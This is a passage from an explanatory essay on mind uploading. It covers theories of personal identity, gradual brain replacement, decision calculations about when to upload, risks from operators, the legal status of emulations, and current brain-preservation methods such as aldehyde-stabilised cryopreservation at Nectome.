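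Under a stricter rule, a person survives only if nobody else is equally continuous with her psychologically. Olson points out that this would make a harmless scan fatal. If Martians scanned his brain and ran a copy, he would cease to exist and be replaced by someone with his body and memories, without anyone noticing. Supporters can add that the person with the original body is the one who survives, but they then have to explain why the body matters in this case and not when the scan destroys it.

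The pessimistic argument assumes that BioDave alone is Dave. BioDave and DigiDave are clearly different people, because they start having different experiences as soon as the upload wakes, but that doesn't by itself show that DigiDave isn't Dave. The assumption is natural, and the bodily view supports it, but a believer in branching would deny it. The case also feels decisive partly because people imagine it from BioDave's position after the scan, when he has a life of his own to lose, rather than from Dave's position before it, when both lives lie in his future.

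If a woman has a harmless scan on Monday and dies on Friday, then on nearly any view of personal identity, the upload doesn't extend the life of the person who dies on Friday. It has none of her experiences since Monday, and she won't wake up in the computer when her heart stops.

### Two copies from one scan

Suppose the scan destroys the brain and the laboratory starts two uploads from the same data. Both remember the same life and got those memories in the same way. If each upload is the same person as the woman, the two must also be the same person as each other. But there are two of them, so at most one is her, and nothing about either gives it a better claim.

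Parfit's answer relies on a case in which surgeons divide a brain and transplant each half into a different body. People can live and remain conscious with one hemisphere, so if only one transplant worked, the patient would presumably survive. If both worked, the patient couldn't be identical to both people who woke up, yet it would be odd to call this as bad as death, since the only difference is that a second transplant succeeded. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. A person can have relation R to two successors at once.

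In Parfit's view, someone who knows how the bodies and minds are related has no deeper fact left to discover about whether the upload is the same person. The question may be like asking whether a chess club that closed and reopened years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club or a new one. Someone could know everything that happened to the club and still have no answer.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the pessimistic argument is that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave in the sense that matters, though he isn't identical to both. People who want to upload tend to overlook a drawback of this reply. Parfit found that his view made his own death seem less bad, because less depended on whether some future person was him. Someone who fully accepts that view has less reason to fear destructive scanning, but also less reason to spend a fortune on avoiding death.

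Michael Cerullo, who works with two organisations that promote brain preservation and emulation, thinks Parfit leaves out consciousness. In his theory, branching identity, the continuity of consciousness can split. A being continues someone's consciousness if it is active and contains at least half of that person's psychological structure at the moment of copying. He bases the one-half threshold on patients who survive losing a brain hemisphere. Both uploads would therefore continue the woman's consciousness, then become separate people as their experiences diverged.

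Cerullo's best evidence comes from epilepsy patients treated by cutting most of the connections between the two halves of the brain. He interprets tests on these patients as showing that they have two streams of consciousness instead of one. Researchers still dispute that interpretation. Even if it is right, both halves come from the original brain, so the tests don't show that a stream of consciousness can continue in a computer that shares no matter with the brain.

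Cerullo also adapts Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. In his version, machines take over from all of a person's neurons and hand control back every 30 milliseconds, faster than anyone can perceive. If only the biological brain could carry the person's identity, a new person would appear and disappear in the middle of a single experience, without anyone noticing. Cerullo finds this absurd, but it's less absurd than dancing qualia, where someone fails to notice that red has turned blue. In Cerullo's version the experience doesn't change, so there is nothing to notice, and the argument can't show that the same person is having it.

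Cerullo concludes from branching that a destructive scan is better than a harmless one, because a harmless scan leaves behind someone who still has to die. A person who accepts his theory might agree, but anyone who gives the bodily view a serious chance should prefer the harmless scan, because it leaves her alive if the theory is wrong.

Other philosophers try to allow two survivors without giving up identity. David Lewis suggested that there were two people all along, who shared one body until they separated, as two routes can share a stretch of road. The number of people in a room today would then depend on whether a technician copies one of them next year. Mark Walker rejects Lewis's account in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* and instead applies the distinction between types and tokens to people. The word "the" is one type with several tokens on this page, and one person might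 likewise have several tokens.

Olson tests such ideas with a story about two societies that own copies of a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica about his work, because it would be unkind to put Wittgenstein himself through the ordeal. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. If uploading preserves identity, the British couldn't make a mere replica, because both societies would do exactly the same thing with the data. Walker could accept that result, but it's hard to reconcile with the ordinary difference between an original and a copy.

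On the further-fact view, one upload could have the woman's soul and the other lack it, but nobody could find out which one had it. Lawmakers would need some other rule for who inherits her property. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, treat identity after uploading as something society constructs. That could work well for property and marriage, but the woman still wouldn't know before the scan whether she should expect to wake up.

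### Replacing the brain gradually

Gradual replacement seems to avoid all this, because there is only ever one working brain. In his argument for optimism, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each month's replacement leaves him the same person, then he is still Dave after 100 months, when no neurons are left. Anyone who denies this has to say that one of the small replacements killed him, or that survival comes in degrees and he died gradually.

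Chalmers strengthens the case by keeping Dave awake throughout, so that his stream of consciousness is never interrupted. He then speeds up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is very close to a destructive scan with one copy. So either destructive uploading preserves Dave or the speed of replacement affects whether he survives.

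On the bodily view, whether the patient survives depends on whether the organism or the brain has to last. If it's the organism, he survives as chips replace his brain, provided the rest of his body lives on, but he dies if the staff discard the body and keep only a program. If it's the brain, he survives only if a silicon brain can be the same brain as the original. Corabi and Schneider are pessimistic even about gradual replacement, because they think it raises the same problems as instant replacement.

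Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that the speed at which a brain's neurons are replaced can't determine whether the person survives. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. They see no rate between that and an instant swap at which replacement would suddenly begin to kill the person, and they find it no more believable that the person would partly survive. They conclude that either gradual replacement and scanning both preserve the person or neither does.

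Weber disagrees, because the speed of replacement matters for ordinary things. A car that gets new parts over many years is still the same car, but if mechanics throw away every part and build the same model overnight, the owner has a new one. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state causes its own later state. A new part takes time to become an established part of the whole. If the surgeons work slowly, established parts produce most of the brain's next state, but if they replace everything at once, new parts produce all of it.

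Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which each new part takes three units of time to become established. Replacing one part per unit of time leaves 97 established parts after ten units. Replacing five per unit leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. In general, if the whole replacement takes time T and each new part takes time s to become established, the established share never falls below about 1 − s/T. It reaches zero if T is no longer than s.

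Applying the same formula to a brain with 86 billion neurons shows how much depends on s.

| Time to replace the whole brain | Neurons replaced per second | Lowest established share if s is one second | Lowest established share if s is one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 1 million | over 99.99% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 24 million | 99.97% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 8.6 billion | 90% | 0% |
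| An instant | all at once | 0% | 0% |

Nobody knows what s would be for an artificial neuron or how to measure it. A chip might count as established once it has exchanged a few signals with its neighbours, or only after it has helped store some new memories. An hour-long operation would be gradual enough if s is a second, but no better than a destructive scan if s is a day. Weber accepts that some borderline cases may have no definite answer. He shows that preferring gradual replacement is reasonable, but surgeons still wouldn't know what speed is safe.

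Slowing the process down doesn't remove the duplication problem either. The devices could lift out each neuron undamaged, and staff could put the neurons back together in another skull. This would leave a silicon brain that never stopped working and a biological brain made of all the original cells. Thomas Hobbes raised the same puzzle about the ship of Theseus by imagining that someone kept the old planks and rebuilt the ship from them. People who judge identity by the original material would pick the rebuilt brain as the same person, and people who judge it by unbroken mental activity would pick the silicon one.

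Gradual uploading could produce two equal candidates, though Olson thinks such a case would be a lot harder to construct. Suppose the devices that replace neurons send their work by radio to two computers, which do the same calculations and take turns, second by second, controlling the remaining brain. When the last neuron has gone, technicians separate the computers and give each its own robot body. The result is two people with equal claims to be the patient, although every change was small and the patient was awake throughout. Weber could call this one machine that later splits in two, but that would make it another version of Parfit's divided brain case.

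Gradual replacement hides the duplication problem but doesn't solve it for someone who relies on psychological continuity or an unbroken stream of consciousness, because in the usual story nobody happens to make a second copy. It is still a better bet than a destructive scan, because it could satisfy the narrow psychological view and some bodily views, while a destructive scan satisfies neither. Chalmers says he would be happy to undergo gradual replacement if his biological brain were slowing down.

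He also expects gradual uploading to convince most people that the upload is the same person. But a patient's word is no better evidence of identity than of consciousness, because a new person with the old memories would also remember having existed all along.

### Agar's wager

A person may have to decide whether to upload before any of this is settled. Agar (2011) argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that she should refuse a destructive upload unless she is nearly certain it will work. His concern is that the upload might have no experiences, but the same reasoning applies if it might be conscious but a different person. If she refuses, she lives whether or not uploading would have worked. If she uploads, she lives with extra benefits if it works and dies if it doesn't. Agar thinks even a 20% chance of failure is enough to make uploading irrational.

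The philosopher Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that nobody can avoid everything that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions carry some risk of death. This is a good answer to people who refuse uploading because of a tiny risk, but a weaker one if the risk is one in five, which few healthy people would accept for an operation they didn't need.

The wager depends more on what a person gives up by uploading. Let L be the number of good years she has left if she refuses, U the value of the uploaded life in good years, and p the chance that she survives the upload. If she wants the most good years on average, she should upload only if p × U is greater than L, which means p must be greater than L/U.

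Agar expects medicine to extend life greatly before uploading arrives, and cites a forecast of thousand-year lifespans. Someone who could live 1,000 years without uploading, or 1,200 as an upload, would need to be more than 83% confident of surviving the procedure, so 80% confidence isn't enough. If uploading offered 10,000 years, she would need only 10%. Agar replies that further increases in a benefit matter less and less to the person choosing. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same. His conclusion depends on this claim as much as on the risk of death.

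For someone with an ordinary lifespan, the required chance of survival falls quickly as the remaining years run out.

| Good years left if she refuses | Chance of survival needed if the uploaded life is worth 100 good years | Chance needed if it is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three months | 0.25% | 0.025% |

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone who is terminally ill. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb imagines a salesman offering it to a patient on the last day of life, when there is almost no life left to lose.

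Suppose the woman who gave an upload on ordinary chips a 63% chance of being conscious thinks a conscious upload would have a 50% chance of being her. If the technology works perfectly, her chance of survival is about 31%. If surviving as an upload would give her 100 good years, uploading offers her about 31 on average. That is fewer than the 45 she might have left at forty, so she should refuse then, but more than the ten she might have left at seventy-five, when the calculation favours uploading.

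But that sum leaves out the option of uploading later. Suppose she has 20 good years left and an 80% chance of getting an equally good scan at the end of them. Uploading now is worth 31 years, while waiting is worth 20 + 0.8 × 31, or about 45. On these numbers, she should wait until she has about six good years left. If she could raise that chance to 95%, she should wait until she has about a year and a half left.

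## Weighing the benefits and harms of uploading

The calculations about when to upload valued an uploaded life at 100 or 1,000 good years, but they didn't cover what would make those years good. Even if uploading works and the upload is the same person, life in a computer could turn out badly, sometimes in ways that have no equivalent in an ordinary life.

### What an uploaded person could gain

The main benefit is a longer life. An emulation can't die of heart failure or cancer, and technicians can move it to new machines when the old ones wear out. Its mind may still deteriorate, though. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an imaginary human emulation whose performance drops sharply after about a hundred years of experience unless the company running her resets her. Her decline is only an assumption, but nobody knows whether a human brain's learning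 rules would still work after 300 years, because no one has lived that long.

Uploading would cure only some diseases, because a scan copies the brain as it is. If a woman has already lost synapses to Alzheimer's disease, her upload would lack them too, but the disease need not get any worse, since modellers can leave out the proteins that drive it. Depression or a fear of spiders would probably carry over, because the emulation copies the circuits responsible.

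Backups would protect an upload against accidents. Suppose technicians store copies at three sites, and each site has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. The real chance may be higher, because one bankruptcy or court order could remove all three copies. An upload who made a backup every night would lose at most a day of memories. Anders Sandberg, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that such "partial deaths" seem less bad than ordinary ones.

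Backups also suit some views of identity better than others. Someone might choose gradual replacement because she thinks only an unbroken process can preserve her. If a fire then destroyed the machine running her mind, restoring her from a file would not preserve that continuity.

Science and medicine would benefit too. Researchers could stop an emulation, change one type of receptor and rerun the same minute with everything else unchanged, which they can't do with a living brain. But most of this benefit would go to people other than the one emulated. Sandberg considers an emulation that volunteers for a painful or even lethal experiment, expecting the staff to delete it and restore a backup. The restored version would not remember the pain, but the volunteer would still have felt it.

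### Whether a very long life would be tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay that an endless life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who has used an elixir to stay 42 for 300 years. Everything that could interest a woman of her character has already happened to her. She is bored and cold, and refuses to take the elixir again.

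Williams thought that what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to stay alive. If Elina's character stays the same, she eventually uses up these desires. If it changes enough to give her new ones, her future life no longer serves anything she cares about now.

John Martin Fischer, another philosopher, replied that people can enjoy some pleasures again and again if they leave enough time between them. Few people tire of music or good meals permanently. Williams's point about changing character also seems too strong. A seven-year-old has a reason to want to grow up, even though she shares very few desires with the seventy-year-old she will become.

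Even if Williams is right that an endless life would become boring, an upload could still enjoy 400 years before getting bored. Elina could end her life by no longer taking the elixir, and an upload that could shut itself down would have the same option. But its operators might prefer to remove the boredom. Emma's company finds that she does paperwork best when she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday, so it keeps putting her in that state, and she isn't bored only because the company decides what she remembers.

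### Living on someone else's computer

An upload depends on whoever runs its hardware. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. An upload needs working chips, electricity and intact data, and one company might control them all. Chomanski compares this to the dependence of a very small child, except that the upload's dependence might never end.

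He imagines a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The genie will also put a device in the child that lets Balthasar change the child's moods or kill the child. Accepting the offer would be fine if everyone were perfectly just, and monstrous if everyone were a sadist. In the real world, it depends on what stops Balthasar from abusing his power. An embryo can't agree to be in someone's power, but a woman considering uploading can, much as a passenger agrees to depend on a pilot, though the passenger does so for only a few hours.

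This dependence could make uploading worse than death. Suppose a successful upload has a 95% chance of 100 good years and a 5% chance of 1,000 years of misery under an abusive operator. If each bad year cancels out a good one, uploading is worth 95 − 50, or 45 good years on average. If the chance of abuse is 10%, it is worth 90 − 100, or −10 years, and she should refuse. But if she could reliably switch herself off after one bad year, that 10% risk would subtract only a tenth of a year on average. A reliable way to switch herself off may therefore matter more to her than how long she is promised to live. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the risk of a hostile operator may worry people more if they believe the upload would be them.

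Sandberg's remedy, which Chomanski quotes, is to give emulated people strict privacy and either ownership of their hardware or legal protection for it, because the hardware is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski objects that the officials enforcing these rules would be no more trustworthy than the operators. He would rather have companies compete to protect emulations that can pay, or countries compete to attract them as taxpaying citizens. Someone planning to upload could sign a contract with a protection company before the scan.

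Competition between operators helps only if the upload can leave. An abusive operator could refuse to hand over the data, or hand it over but secretly keep a copy, which it could continue to abuse. So the upload would still need a legal right to move, and inspectors who could enter the data centre without the operator's permission.

### Copying, editing and deletion

An operator could copy an upload without its knowledge. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg's concerns include people bootlegging digital minds and disputes over who owns a brain scan. A stolen copy would remember a contract that its new owner had never signed. Ordinary encryption protects only a stored file, because the computer has to decrypt the file to run it. To prevent copying, tamper-resistant hardware would have to keep even the operator from reading the machine's memory.

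Editing is harder to do well than copying. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes a prediction that experiments in altering emulations would leave most of them cognitively impaired or mentally ill, though a few might become more productive. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that has got past such experiments. The company deletes Emma's belief that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems and adjusts her values until they feel authentic to her.

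The sealed quiz about private memories would catch crude damage but not a change of opinion like Emma's. An upload might want some edits, such as the removal of a phobia. It should consent to them beforehand, and someone outside the company should judge the result, because a company that can edit a person can also make that person pleased with the edit.

The harm of deleting a copy depends on what else survives. If technicians start a second copy and delete it an hour later, the main loss is an hour of memories. If they delete it after ten years, they destroy friendships and plans that no other copy has. Even after an hour, the copy might not want to die, and the original's permission might not comfort it much.

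### Who could afford it

The first people to be uploaded would probably be very rich. By the earlier memory estimate, running one emulated person would take about 9,400 of today's newer chips. If each chip cost $1 an hour to rent, that would come to about $82 million a year. If the rental price halved every two years, the annual cost would fall to about $80,000 after 20 years. An upload would have to keep paying to run, so one that ran out of money might be paused indefinitely.

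The usual reply is that rich customers pay for a technology's development and everyone else gets it later. That is reasonable for phones, but many people would die during those 20 years. Long-lived uploads could also accumulate a lot of wealth. For example, $1 million growing at 3% a year above inflation becomes about $370 million after 200 years. These are good arguments for taxes and public funding, but weaker ones for a ban, which would take the option away from the rich without giving it to anyone else. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) lists equitable access as one subject of an ethics framework the group is still developing.

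### Animals used in development

Researchers would emulate animals long before they emulated a person. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy", under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, they shouldn't pinch an emulated mouse's tail either. Sandberg doesn't expect agreement on whether software can suffer, so he recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach, in which researchers give emulations virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model.

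This precaution takes little effort, but it limits what researchers can learn. An emulated mouse without a pain system doesn't guard an injured paw, so it isn't a full emulation, and researchers couldn't use it to test painkillers. In MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, Michael Cook remarks that an emulated brain would be useful for drug testing as long as it could suffer. He considers rights for software so absurd that they cast doubt on animal rights too. But rights for software are absurd only if emulated animals definitely feel nothing, and he doesn't show that.

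Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* describes the hope that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. Using more animals could cancel out the benefit. Suppose a laboratory replaces a painful experiment on 50 mice with one on 2,000 emulated mice. If emulated pain would be as bad as real pain, the expected suffering falls only if the chance that an emulated mouse feels pain is below 2.5%. Few people could justify being that confident that emulated mice feel no pain, so the laboratory should use painkillers or emulate fewer mice.

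The law might not protect emulated animals. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most, and that emulated animals can't hire protection companies. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse, but also to want it to happen.

### Failed human emulations and consent

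Sandberg expects that early scans of people might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. Even a good scan could lead to suffering if staff had to adjust the model while it ran. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, who begins as an average of thousands of people's brains. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and about a million more before she can think coherently.

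A company could avoid much of this by working out the settings in animals and small pieces of human tissue first. Some of Bradley and Saad's objections also wouldn't apply to an upload made for a patient's own benefit, because they mainly concern minds that companies create, test and sell as workers. But months of testing would involve some of the same confinement and surveillance, so the patient needs to know about them before she agrees.

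A person's consent to being uploaded matters most if the upload is still her. If the upload is someone new, she has consented on another person's behalf. Since nobody can prove which is true, laboratories should get her consent and also appoint an independent guardian who can stop the emulation. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes a review board, a specially certified psychiatrist or a lawyer for this role. Chomanski doubts that boards would do much good, because there is little solid evidence that existing ones protect research subjects. A guardian might do better than those boards because it would have only one person to protect.

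The patient should say how many copies she agrees to and what the staff may do with them. Her permission shouldn't bind the upload forever. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw, and an upload should be able to as well.

### Whether pausing someone harms them

A paused emulation feels nothing and notices no gap when it resumes, so the harm comes from what it misses. An hour's pause is like a nap, but after a 30-year pause the emulation's husband and friends might be dead. If nobody has the duty or the money to restart the emulation, a pause is hardly different from deletion. A guardian should set a date to review any pause, and the company running the emulation should set aside money for the restart in advance.

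Running someone slowly causes a similar loss. If a grandmother's emulation ran 100 times slower than a brain, ten years of her grandson's life would pass in about five weeks of hers. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg asks whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they can take part in ordinary society.

### A first emulation that asks to be switched off

Suppose the first human emulation is of a man who died of cancer and had agreed to the scan. On the third day he says he can't feel himself breathing, he is terrified, and he wants the staff to switch him off.

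His words can't prove that he is conscious, but if he is, they are the best evidence of what is wrong. Under Sandberg's principle, the staff should respond as they would to a living patient who said the same thing. A good doctor would relieve a terrified patient's distress, look for the cause and check that he understood what he was asking for, rather than ignore him or end his life after one request.

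The staff can also stop his experience immediately and keep everything they need to resume it, which no hospital can do.

| What the staff do | If he feels nothing | If he is suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Keep him running | They lose nothing | He goes on suffering |
| Pause him | They lose some research time | His suffering stops and he may recover later |
| Delete him | They lose the emulation | His suffering stops but he can't recover |

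The staff should pause him, because pausing does little harm if he feels nothing and helps a great deal if he is suffering. It also gives him what he asked for, at least for now. They can then search the recorded activity for a fault without running him again. If they find that the software left out signals from his lungs, they can add those signals and wake him briefly, with a virtual sedative, to ask what he wants.

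If an emulated person is calm, understands his situation and still wants to stop, the people running the emulation should let him. Many legal systems allow a competent patient to refuse a ventilator, and the computer keeps him alive in much the same way. Sandberg, quoted by MercatorNet, warns that if ethics forbids pulling the plug on a person, it also forbids doing so to that person's emulation. He fears that laboratories could end up with many incurable emulation "patients" who need a lot of resources. But this applies most clearly to emulations that want to continue or can't decide. Storing them would also be far cheaper than running them, since the 2.7 petabytes of synapse data for one person would fit on 135 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

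The staff may want to start again from the original scan with better settings. If the new attempt worked, the man would wake without any memory of the three bad days. He might well have agreed to this if they had asked him before the scan. But each failed attempt could create another terrified man, so the staff need good evidence that they have fixed the fault before they try again.

### Property, marriage and the vote

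If a doctor certifies a woman's death after a destructive scan, existing law would normally end her marriage, pass her property to her heirs and remove her from the electoral roll. Her upload would own nothing unless a court accepted that it was her. Lawmakers have so far written about AI rather than uploads, but some of their wording would probably cover both.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported that at least nine US state legislatures had introduced or passed measures denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had passed theirs by June 2026, and Oklahoma's House had approved one 94 to 2. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court. None of the measures has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science.

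*H. B. No. 469*, a bill in the Ohio General Assembly's 2025–26 session, shows how such wording could affect an upload. It defines AI as software, or any other system, that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produces its outputs by computation. A lawyer might argue that an emulation isn't a simulation, but a judge would probably use the everyday meaning, which would cover an emulation. An uploaded woman would then be legally nonsentient and couldn't be anyone's wife. She couldn't own property, and anything she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating her. The bill doesn't mention voting, but without legal personhood she would be unlikely to get a vote.

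The bill would also rule out one of Sandberg's main protections, because an upload that can't own property can't own its hardware. Before the scan, the woman could put money in a trust and have human trustees pay for the computers, much as people leave money for the care of a pet. That might keep her running, but she might have no right to sue if the trustees stopped paying.

Legislators mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. They could exempt emulations of individual human brains and still do this, as long as operators remained liable for their own mistakes. Companies would have to show a scan and test results, because otherwise they might try to pass off chatbots as people. The Regulatory Review suggests a ten-year expiry date, or a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

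*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) rejects full legal personality based on inherent qualities until a machine demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts. An upload could explain its actions as well as the original person could, but it couldn't prove to a doubter that it had experiences. This standard might therefore exclude an upload that really was the same person.

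Copies make all of this harder. Sandberg asks whether a contract would bind every copy, whether each would get an equal share of the original's property, and how to stop people from copying themselves to gain extra votes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* emphasises that people with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. If every copy had a vote, elections would favour whoever could afford the most computers.

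A workable rule would be for each person to name one legal successor before the scan. That upload would keep the person's house and vote, and the marriage if the spouse agreed. Any other copy would have protection from abuse and deletion but would inherit nothing. The rule works less well for crimes. If only the successor were responsible for what the original did, a murderer could name one copy to go to prison and leave the others free, although they would all remember the murder.

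Uploads may win protection from abuse more easily than the right to vote. Caviola and Saad found that experts expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade of the first one, but only limited support for full civil rights. Caviola and Saad had asked the experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system. Voters might be more sympathetic to uploaded people, though perhaps not to those whose property they had inherited.

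## Uploading before or after a natural death

Existing law would treat a destructive scan as a death, so lawmakers have to decide whether anyone may have one while still alive. Waiting for a natural death avoids that problem, but a brain starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply. For now, people can only make choices about preservation. Someone can scan a well-preserved brain decades later, but better scanners may not help if technicians preserved it badly.

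A person could have her brain preserved while she is healthy, during a terminal illness or after a natural death. Terminal illness has two rows in this table because the law treats preservation minutes before the heart stops very differently from preservation minutes after.

| When preservation starts | What she gives up | Likely condition of the brain | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| In good health | Decades of life | As good as it can be | The surgeon could face a homicide charge |
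| In terminal illness, before the heart stops | Whatever time she had left | Very good, apart from damage done by the illness | Apparently legal nowhere |
| In terminal illness, minutes after a death through medical aid in dying | Whatever time she had left | Good if the surgeons are quick enough | Possible in some places, but largely untested |
| After a natural death | Nothing | Often poor, depending on the delay | Already on offer |

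### Why the delay matters

Technicians preserve a whole brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels, a step called perfusion. Once the heart stops, the smallest vessels begin to swell and clog. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, a systematic review, describes a progressive loss of flow through them. The chemicals then miss some parts of the brain.

A brain may still contain most of its wiring long after preserving it through the blood vessels stops working well. McKenzie and colleagues asked people who work in brain preservation when it would become impossible, even with future technology, to trace 95% of synapses back to their cells if the body were cooled within minutes of death. Most thought the chance of this would reach 50% between a few hours and a few days after death.

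Even a fairly short delay between death and preservation can damage the brain. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Aurelia Song of the American preservation company Nectome describes perfusing the body of a 46-year-old man about 90 minutes after he died. He had the nerve disease ALS and had donated his body to science. Song considers his the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. But the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth looked at the images and didn't think anyone could trace the neurons in them, and the chemicals had missed some regions entirely. Song had hoped that preservation could start up to two hours after death, which would have let Nectome work with hospices, but she gave up that plan after seeing results like these.

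Ordinary customers usually wait much longer. Harms (2026), in *Nectome all that I know*, is 90% confident that most people who sign up for cryonics (preservation by cold) wait more than a day between legal death and the procedure. Harms is not a neutral source, having visited Nectome and bought two of its advance offers. In a study of 77 human donors, *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking*, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) note that several earlier studies linked longer delays to worse perfusion, though researchers understand little about how the damage develops.

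If the vessels are blocked, technicians can soak the brain instead. Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit, lists chemical fixation for $45,000 in *Services* and sends its staff to customers across the continental United States after they die. Soaking is slow. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, by the developers of one such method, reports that antifreeze takes about ten months to spread evenly through a fixed human brain, and that freezing the brain too early seems to leave ice damage. The fixative also has to soak in, and the deepest regions may decay before it reaches them. Only 6 of the 22 practitioners thought that soaking alone, even under ideal conditions, was likely to preserve the connections across a whole human brain.

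### Fixing a brain or only cooling it

In traditional cryonics, technicians replace much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze chemicals, called cryoprotectants, so that it turns glassy instead of forming ice, and then store it at around −196°C. The antifreeze draws water out of the cells and shrinks the brain. In an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, researchers who treated rabbit brains this way saw no ice damage, but the shrinkage was bad enough to obscure the anatomy. They also examined samples of human cortex, where the cells looked dehydrated but mostly intact, and partly diluting the antifreeze restored the normal shape of some of them. Traditional cryonics may therefore preserve more information than the images show, but customers can't be sure that it does.

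Fixation uses aldehydes, chemicals that lock tissue in place by linking its proteins together. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Song developed, combines the two approaches. Technicians add the aldehydes first. Once the tissue is fixed, they can add the antifreeze slowly enough to avoid crushing the cells.

This method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* explains that a winner of the large prize had to preserve the connectome of a large mammal's whole brain. Hayworth, who founded the organisation, watched the work for three days, put tamper-proof seals on the samples whenever he left them, and did the final cutting and imaging himself. He and another neuroscientist then traced neurons through samples from different regions. This is good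 evidence that the chemistry works in animals when the procedure starts while the animal is under anaesthesia and its heart is still beating.

Fixed tissue is also easier to store. Nectome plans to keep brains at about −32°C. Song left half of a fixed rat brain in an oven at 60°C overnight, and it looked nearly as good as the half in the freezer. A power cut would therefore do less damage to a fixed brain than to one preserved by cold alone. The company's researchers estimate that key molecules would degrade by only 0.1% in about 6,000 years, but Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) points out that this figure is projected from chemistry, not measured.

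No current technology can bring fixed tissue back to life. This hardly matters to someone who wants to be uploaded, because the scan would destroy the tissue anyway, but it matters a lot to someone who thinks she can survive only in her own body. Cooling alone leaves open the possibility of warming the original brain, and in 2025 researchers restored electrical activity in mouse brain tissue that they had frozen. Reviving a whole person would be far harder. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, a 2022 review, lists damage from freezing, lack of oxygen, toxic antifreeze and temperature stress, which doctors would have to repair before they could treat whatever the person died of.

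The practitioners thought emulation had the best chance of ever reviving people preserved by 2025. On average they gave it 62%, compared with 53% for rebuilding the brain with molecule-sized machines and 23% for more conventional repair of its cells. Fixation is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to be uploaded, if it is available quickly. The case for either preservation method is much weaker for someone who would accept only biological revival.

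### Nectome's plan in 2018

Nectome first tried to sell preservation before it could legally provide it. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* brought the plan to public attention in March 2018. According to Fortune (2018), the company intended to anaesthetise terminally ill customers and start embalming them while they were still alive. It had 25 paying customers, including Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, the start-up programme backing it. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that the deposits totalled more than $200,000.

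Neuroscientists criticised the company, and within weeks the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended a research subcontract with it. MIT cited the "scientific premises" behind the company's commercial plans and some of its public statements (UPI, 2018). The founders then told Live Science that they had no plans to try the procedure on anyone soon.

The critics had a good case against the marketing. Song's method had preserved the structure of animals' brains, but the company was offering people a backup of their minds, a much larger claim. The research itself was respectable enough that the US National Institutes of Health had given it nearly $1 million. Song spent the following years making the method work after legal death, so that the company wouldn't need a change in the law.

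### Five pigs

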